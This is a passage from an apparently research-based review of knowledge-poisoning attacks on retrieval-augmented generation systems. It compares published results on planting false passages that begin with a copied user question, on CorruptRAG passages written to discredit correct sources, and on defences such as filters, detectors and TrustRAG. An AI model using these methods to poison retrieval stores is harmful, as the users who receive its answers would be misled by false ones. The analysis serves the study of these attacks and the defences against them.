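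None of these studies measured how often people repeat a question word for word. The researchers took questions from datasets, wrote their own, or had a language model write them, then sent either the same string or a version reworded by a machine. They could measure repetition from a deployed system's logs, but the figure would vary with the system. Employees asking a company tool about holiday leave may well use the same few phrases, while people describing a medical problem probably won't.

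The missing figure matters less than it seems, at least for *PoisonedRAG*'s set-up. If r is the share of users who type the exact question, and everyone else types something like GPT-4's paraphrases, the average F1 is 0.83 + 0.13r on Natural Questions and 0.70 + 0.19r on MS MARCO. F1 is therefore 0.83 and 0.70 even if nobody types the exact question, and about 0.84 and 0.72 if one user in ten does. The objection weakens the claim that an attack works nearly every time much more than the claim that it works at all.

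Differences in wording are a bigger problem for the attacker when users depart further from the expected question than GPT-4 did. Someone who doesn't know a product's name may describe it instead, which removes the rarest word from the question. The attacker may also be wrong about what people want to know, in which case guessing the phrasing correctly doesn't help.

### How much depends on the exact words

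Together with the earlier results for false text alone, the paraphrase test makes it possible to divide the retrieval F1 into rough parts:

| Part of the retrieval F1 | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| False text alone | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Added by the copied question, even under paraphrase | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Added only when the wording is identical | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.89 |

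By this estimate, copying the question keeps about three-quarters of its benefit on Natural Questions when the user paraphrases the question, and nearly two-thirds on MS MARCO. Exact wording accounts for 14% of the total F1 on Natural Questions, 21% on MS MARCO, and no measurable share on HotpotQA.

The estimate assumes that the false text alone would do as well with a paraphrased question as with the original, which Zou and colleagues did not test. It would probably do slightly worse, because the false texts are likely to share some words with the original question. In that case, part of the 0.13 and 0.19 is due to the false text, and the copied question depends on exact wording even less than it appears to in the table.

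*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* adds figures for an attacker who plants only one passage. The researchers followed Zou and colleagues' set-up, with the same three datasets and Contriever as the retriever, and used the original wording throughout:

| Share of questions with the planted passage in the top five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text alone | 56% | 100% | 46% |
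| Question plus false text | 99% | 100% | 97% |

For 43% of the questions from Natural Questions and 51% of those from MS MARCO, a single planted passage was retrieved only when it included the copied question. Without the copied question, a false text on the right subject was retrieved about half the time. The study did not repeat this comparison with paraphrased questions, so how much of the gain would remain is unknown.

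A further result from the same test suggests that much of the benefit of copying the question would remain if the user worded it differently. Adding a single-token prefix, which the researchers chose by querying the embedding model, raised the share on Natural Questions from 56% to 86%. Many false texts were evidently so close to the top five that a small increase in similarity to the question was enough, and a slightly mismatched copy of the question could provide that too.

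Any sentence that names the subject, even one that isn't a question, might produce much of the gain that remains after a paraphrase, but none of these studies tested this by putting such a sentence in front of the false text. All the figures in the last two tables come from Contriever. BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so a paraphrase that replaces the rare words should reduce the benefit of copying the question more on BM25 than on Contriever, but none of the paraphrase tests reports a result for copied questions on BM25.

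## From a retrieved passage to a false answer

A planted passage that reaches the top five helps the attacker only if the language model gives the false answer. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the model nearly always did so when all five retrieved passages were planted, and about half the time when only one was.

### The question, the false text and both together

Zou and colleagues told the model to answer briefly from the retrieved passages and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. Before they planted anything, the system correctly answered 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO. They then planted five passages per question. The table shows how often the system, with PaLM 2 as its language model, gave the attacker's answer.

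| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False text alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Question plus false text | 97% | 99% | 91% |

Passages containing only the question filled all five places in the retrieved results, so the model had no false answer to repeat or genuine passage to read. A system that replies "I don't know" to a question it could previously answer also fails its user, but the attack success rate does not count such replies. Zou and colleagues do not report how often they occurred.

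Adding the question to the false text raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on Natural Questions and 34 on MS MARCO. Retrieval can explain most of this gain, because at least twice as many planted passages reached the model. On HotpotQA, the false text succeeded every time without the question.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and Zou and colleagues ran the same test on seven other models of that period: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time across these models and the three datasets. GPT-4 was only slightly more resistant than the smallest LLaMA-2 model (7 billion parameters). The attack's success rate was the same for both on Natural Questions, but five points lower for GPT-4 on HotpotQA and four points lower on MS MARCO. The attack also succeeded on 97% of the claims in the fact-checking test.

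Some attacks failed because a genuine passage was also among the top five retrieved. Others failed because the planted text revealed the correct answer. For example, one planted passage described an imaginary universe in which the acetate ion had been renamed the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave the acetate ion as its answer.

### One planted passage or five

To separate the model's behaviour from the retriever's, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five that the model read. Each planted passage consisted of the question and a false text.

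| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model was evidently not taking a majority vote, since one false passage would always lose to four genuine ones. But the four genuine passages may not all contain the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the five passages normally retrieved for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the passages supported the correct answer. Only one or two passages may therefore contradict a single planted one.

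Each row of the table adds a false passage and removes a genuine one, so the table doesn't show which change matters more. In another test, Zou and colleagues kept five planted passages but raised the number of retrieved passages from five to fifty. Nearly all the planted passages were still retrieved, along with about 45 genuine ones. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. The genuine passages therefore made a large difference, although a model may also handle fifty passages differently from five. Retrieving more text also means each answer takes more computation.

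Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also found evidence that genuine passages matter. They planted passages from *PoisonedRAG* and used Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, to answer the questions. They do not say whether the passages began with the copied question or a computed prefix, so their results are evidence about false texts in general more than about the copied question.

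One test on HotpotQA used one planted passage per question. When all of the evidence for the correct answer was still in the top five retrieved passages, the reply contained the attacker's answer for 10 of 21 questions. The figure was 31 of 57 when only some of the evidence was there, and 19 of 22 when none was. The groups are small, and questions for which the retriever finds no evidence may be harder for other reasons too.

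Dahal and Xiong also tested whether the attack needs more than one planted passage. With five planted per question on Natural Questions, 92 of 100 replies contained the attacker's answer. They reran those 92 questions, keeping only one of the five planted passages each time, and for 91 of the questions at least one passage was enough on its own to produce the attacker's answer.

This seems to contradict the finding that a single planted passage works only about half the time. Competition from genuine passages probably explains the difference. When five planted passages fill the results, removing four leaves the fifth with few or no genuine passages beside it. Zou and colleagues had also selected their false texts for the ability to mislead a model that reads nothing else. The 91 cases show that one passage is usually persuasive enough on its own, and the other four probably help mainly by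 keeping genuine passages out.

### A single passage on newer models

Several studies have now planted a single passage per question in a system that retrieves five:

| Study | Language model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 77% | 57% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 69% | 83% | 69% |
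| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3-8B | 64% | 60% | – |
| Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3.1-70B | – | 57% | – |
| Dahal and Xiong | Mistral-7B | 72% | 80% | – |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested planted passages that consisted of the copied question followed by a false text, as in *PoisonedRAG*. These passages reached the top five for 97% to 100% of the questions, so nearly all the failures happened after retrieval.

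These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones were not clearly harder to mislead. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini on all three datasets. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, but the two gave the attacker's answer about equally often on HotpotQA, with rates of 95% and 96% when five passages were planted.

None of the models in the table is from 2025 or 2026. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, but it changed individual words in the false text to bring it closer to the question, instead of putting the question in front. With five planted passages, the two models gave the attacker's answer to 84% and 81% of the questions from Natural Questions, and to 75% and 73% of those from MS MARCO. Retrieved false text can therefore still mislead newer models,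 but this test doesn't show how they respond to a copied question.

### Mentioning the false answer or giving it

Most of these rates come from string matching, which also counts replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong therefore had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply from Llama-3-8B endorsed the false answer. The numbers are out of 100 questions.

| Dataset and planted passages | Contains the false answer | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
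|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, five | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, one | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, five | 92 | 59 | 25 |

Even if every uncertain reply counted as a successful attack, one planted passage would have misled the model on 44% of HotpotQA questions and 53% of Natural Questions questions. In a sample of 100 replies, the judge had given a definite verdict on 69, and human checkers agreed with 64 of those verdicts.

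Part of the difference on HotpotQA comes from replies that would have contained the false answer anyway. With no planted passages, 17% of HotpotQA replies contained it, compared with 2% on Natural Questions. Many HotpotQA questions ask for a choice between two named people or things, so a correct reply may mention both.

The gap was much smaller when Zou and colleagues judged replies by hand. Their models may have given shorter, more direct replies, or the researchers may have been more willing than the judge to count a reply as a success.

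Wang and colleagues report lower success for copied questions, even with five planted passages. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply strictly matched the attacker's answer. LLaMA-2-7B gave that answer to 54% of the questions from Natural Questions and 60% of those from MS MARCO, while Zou and colleagues had reported 97% and 96% for the same model. Retrieval worked about equally well in both studies, so it can't explain the difference.

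The strict matching may explain some of it, but under the same rule Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded on 90% and 83% of the questions. They also used different false answers, and a different model to write them. The false texts they placed after the copied question may have been less convincing. A planted passage that ranks highly can therefore still fail often, depending on what the false text contains.

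### A single passage written to outweigh the others

When an attacker plants only one passage, it fails about half the time because the model answers from the genuine passages instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an attack called CorruptRAG to overcome this. It plants one passage per question and also copies the question to the front of it. The attacker has to know both the correct answer and the false one, and writes the rest of the passage to discredit sources that give the correct answer.

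Two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions across the same four OpenAI models and three datasets, while the *PoisonedRAG* passages succeeded on 52% to 83%. The retriever returned both kinds of passage for nearly every question, so the difference came almost entirely from the text after the copied question.

Genuine passages also offered less protection against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds correct information for the model to read. It reduced the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* passage from 69% to 14%, but those of the two CorruptRAG versions fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 also made little difference to CorruptRAG's success.

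The success rate of around one half for a single passage applies to false texts that assert a wrong answer without addressing the correct one, and is therefore not an upper limit.

### Does the question also help to mislead the model?

Zou and colleagues suspected that the copied question helps produce the false answer as well as get the passage retrieved. This is plausible, because a passage that opens with the user's question and then answers it looks like a direct reply. Testing this would require giving a model the same false text with and without the question, alongside the same genuine passages. None of the experiments here did exactly that, but several came close.

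On HotpotQA, retrieval was almost equal with and without the question, and adding the question had no measurable benefit. But the false text alone already succeeded every time, so adding the question could not have raised the success rate.

For the other two datasets, the earlier results for different numbers of planted passages allow a rough comparison. On Natural Questions, an average of 2.4 planted passages without the question reached the top five, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. For passages with the question, the success rates for two and three planted passages suggest about 79% at the same average. On MS MARCO, an average of 1.8 passages without the question reached the top five, and the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with about 61% expected for the same number with the question.

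The copied question may account for these gaps, but so may differences between target questions. An average of 2.4 planted passages per question can include some questions with none and others with five. Since the first one or two planted passages add the most to the success rate, such an uneven spread lowers the overall rate. The comparison is therefore consistent with copying the question having a small benefit or none.

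Zou and colleagues also compared the copied question with the computed prefix when equal numbers of planted passages reached the top five. With one planted passage, the question led to more false answers on all three datasets: 48% against 40%, 54% against 51%, and 44% against 35%. With two to four, the computed prefix led to more false answers on HotpotQA, but the question still led to more in most cases on the other two datasets. The question may have done better because the computed prefix's broken phrases made passages less convincing, rather than because the question itself helped.

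The clearest evidence comes from a test of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved the question from the front of the passage to the end. The passage still reached the top five for 98% of the questions, but the success rate fell from 97% to 78% for one version of the attack and from 95% to 87% for the other. Retrieval did not change, so the position of the question must have affected how the model used the passage. Putting the question first may make it clear what the next sentences are answering.

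Moving the question to the end of Zou and colleagues' own passages had no consistent effect. With PaLM 2, attack success fell by one point on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA, and rose by three on MS MARCO. But they planted five passages, so few genuine passages competed with them and any difference would have been hard to detect. The suspicion may well be right for a single passage, but the size of the effect for an ordinary false text is unknown.

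### Systems that assess what they retrieve

Some RAG systems assess the retrieved passages instead of passing them straight to the model. Self-RAG uses a language model trained to decide when it needs retrieved text and to criticise its own answers. CRAG adds a small model that grades the retrieved passages, for example on their relevance to the question. Zou and colleagues tested both with five planted passages per question:

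| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG with PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |

The retriever returned the same share of planted passages in all three systems, so the drop came from later steps. Some of it may be due to differences between the language models, since Self-RAG uses a specially trained one. A relevance check is poorly suited to this attack, because a planted passage addresses the user's question and offers an answer.

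The attack succeeded even less often against the agent from the previous section, partly because the agent's searches differed from the copied question.

Dahal and Xiong tested an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and it did not help. With one planted passage, the number of replies judged to endorse the false answer rose from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong do not establish why, but the model may have treated the genuine passages as the unreliable ones.

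An adapted version of TrustRAG did much better. TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. With one planted passage, endorsed false answers fell from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. With five, they fell from 77 to 9 on HotpotQA and from 59 to 2 on Natural Questions.

It is less clear whether this protection makes answers to ordinary questions less useful. For 147 of 200 such questions on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions, the judge couldn't determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct. These results don't rule out that TrustRAG avoids false answers by giving vague ones.

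### What filters catch

Filters are meant to remove planted passages before the model reads them. One common approach uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which tends to be high for garbled text. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity did not separate planted passages from genuine ones, because any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the genuine text.

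This is unsurprising, because both parts of the planted passage are ordinary English. A person could have written the question, and GPT-4 wrote the false text. It is unclear which model Zou and colleagues used to calculate perplexity, because they name cl100k_base, a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but does not predict them.

Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model. On Natural Questions, passages with a copied question averaged 55, compared with 373 for passages with a computed prefix. This suggests that a perplexity filter is more likely to catch a computed prefix than a copied question. The comparison covers only attack texts, so it doesn't show how genuine passages would score.

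Zou and colleagues also tried removing duplicates by computing a hash of each passage, a short code derived from its exact characters, and removing passages whose hashes matched. The attack succeeded exactly as often as before. The five passages for a question all begin the same way, but GPT-4 had written a different false text for each, so no two were identical.

A filter that looks for partial overlap might do better. Wang and colleagues gave the copied-question passages a repetition score of 0.28, on a scale from 0 (the passages for a question do not repeat each other) to 1 (they all follow one template). They argue that this repetition exposes the passages to deduplication filters. But such a filter would have nothing to compare if the attacker planted only one passage.

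Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that can catch a single planted passage. These use the similarity scores of the five retrieved passages and stop the system from answering if the pattern is unusual. One detector measures the gap between scores and another their spread. They set the thresholds so that each detector should flag about 1% of ordinary questions.

| Planted passages per question | HotpotQA, successful attacks caught | Natural Questions, successful attacks caught |
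|---|---|---|
| One | 59 of 60 by both detectors | 32 of 64 by score gap, 36 of 64 by spread |
| Five | 0 of 96 by both detectors | 1 of 92 by both detectors |

A single planted passage can stand out because it scores well above the genuine ones beside it. When five planted passages fill the results, they all score highly, so there may be no unusual gap between their scores. Even with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 20% of ordinary questions, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA.

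In principle, deduplication and score detectors therefore have opposite weaknesses, because deduplication needs several similar passages and score detectors work best when there is only one. None of these experiments combined the two.

Asking a language model to recognise planted text worked poorly against CorruptRAG. On the Natural Questions dataset, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the detector caught 95% of passages containing explicit instructions to the model, but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of genuine passages.

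*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026), a recent defence, reranks passages by how unstable their match with the question is under small random changes to the text or the retriever. Yin, Qi and Cheng report that *PoisonedRAG* attacks then had very low success, but they tested the version with a computed prefix, and the defence has not been tested on copied questions. The method targets passages whose high scores depend on a few sensitive features. A copied question matches the user's wording in a more ordinary way, so the result may not carry over.

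### Searching for the user's own question

The most obvious check for this tactic is to search each retrieved passage for the user's exact question. This simple text search is fast for five or even fifty passages. In the main *PoisonedRAG* experiment, it would have found every planted passage, because each one began with the user's exact question.

The check would miss planted passages when the user rewords the question, although many would still be retrieved. An operator could instead flag every passage that opens with a question. That would catch planted passages whose question differs from the user's, but it would also flag far more genuine text.

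Many useful pages contain the exact question a user asks, including FAQ pages and forum threads titled with the original poster's question. Genuine passages may also match if an operator has expanded the store with doc2query and kept the predicted queries in the text. Very short queries would match many genuine passages too.

Because attacks are probably rare, even a small rate of false alarms could matter. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 retrieve a genuine FAQ entry with the same wording and one retrieves a planted passage. The check would flag 101 questions, and only one of the flags would be correct. Deleting the flagged passages would remove what may be the best source for the other 100 questions.

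The false-alarm rate of an exact-match check depends on the store, and none of these studies measured it. The closest result is for Sung and colleagues' word-overlap filter, which halved ranking quality on the medical collection even without an attack. An exact-match check should raise fewer false alarms because it also requires the words to be consecutive and in the same order.

A match is therefore a better reason to check where a passage came from than to delete it. An FAQ entry on the company's own website and a recent addition from an unknown account can contain the same question, but the FAQ entry deserves more trust.

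Even a perfect check for copied questions would not stop false texts that don't contain the question. Those texts succeeded on more than half of the target questions in all three datasets.

### Test systems and deployed systems

All of these success rates come from systems that researchers set up themselves. *PoisonedRAG* tested its attack on all of English Wikipedia, using a copy connected to the researchers' own chatbot, and succeeded on 94% to 100% of the target questions. Nobody edited the live encyclopedia or attacked a public service. Dahal and Xiong also state that they did not attack live systems.

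A deployed system may have more steps between the store and the answer. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these steps matter for a different attack, which hid instructions to recommend a product in its description. Earlier tests had given the altered description straight to the language model. When Yin, Wang and colleagues added a retriever and a reranker, about a fifth of the altered descriptions they tested at tenth place in the results were no longer retrieved. The reranker then moved some of the others up.

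The copied question is meant to prevent that loss at retrieval, so the same drop may not occur. But the study shows that success rates on a simplified system can be higher or lower than on a fuller one. Most of the *PoisonedRAG* tests had no reranker, and the model was told to answer from the retrieved passages. Users of a system that shows its sources might also notice that an answer rests on a single unfamiliar page.

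These studies show that copying the question can work under the tested conditions, but none of them documents a real attacker using the tactic against a deployed system or estimates how often anyone uses it.
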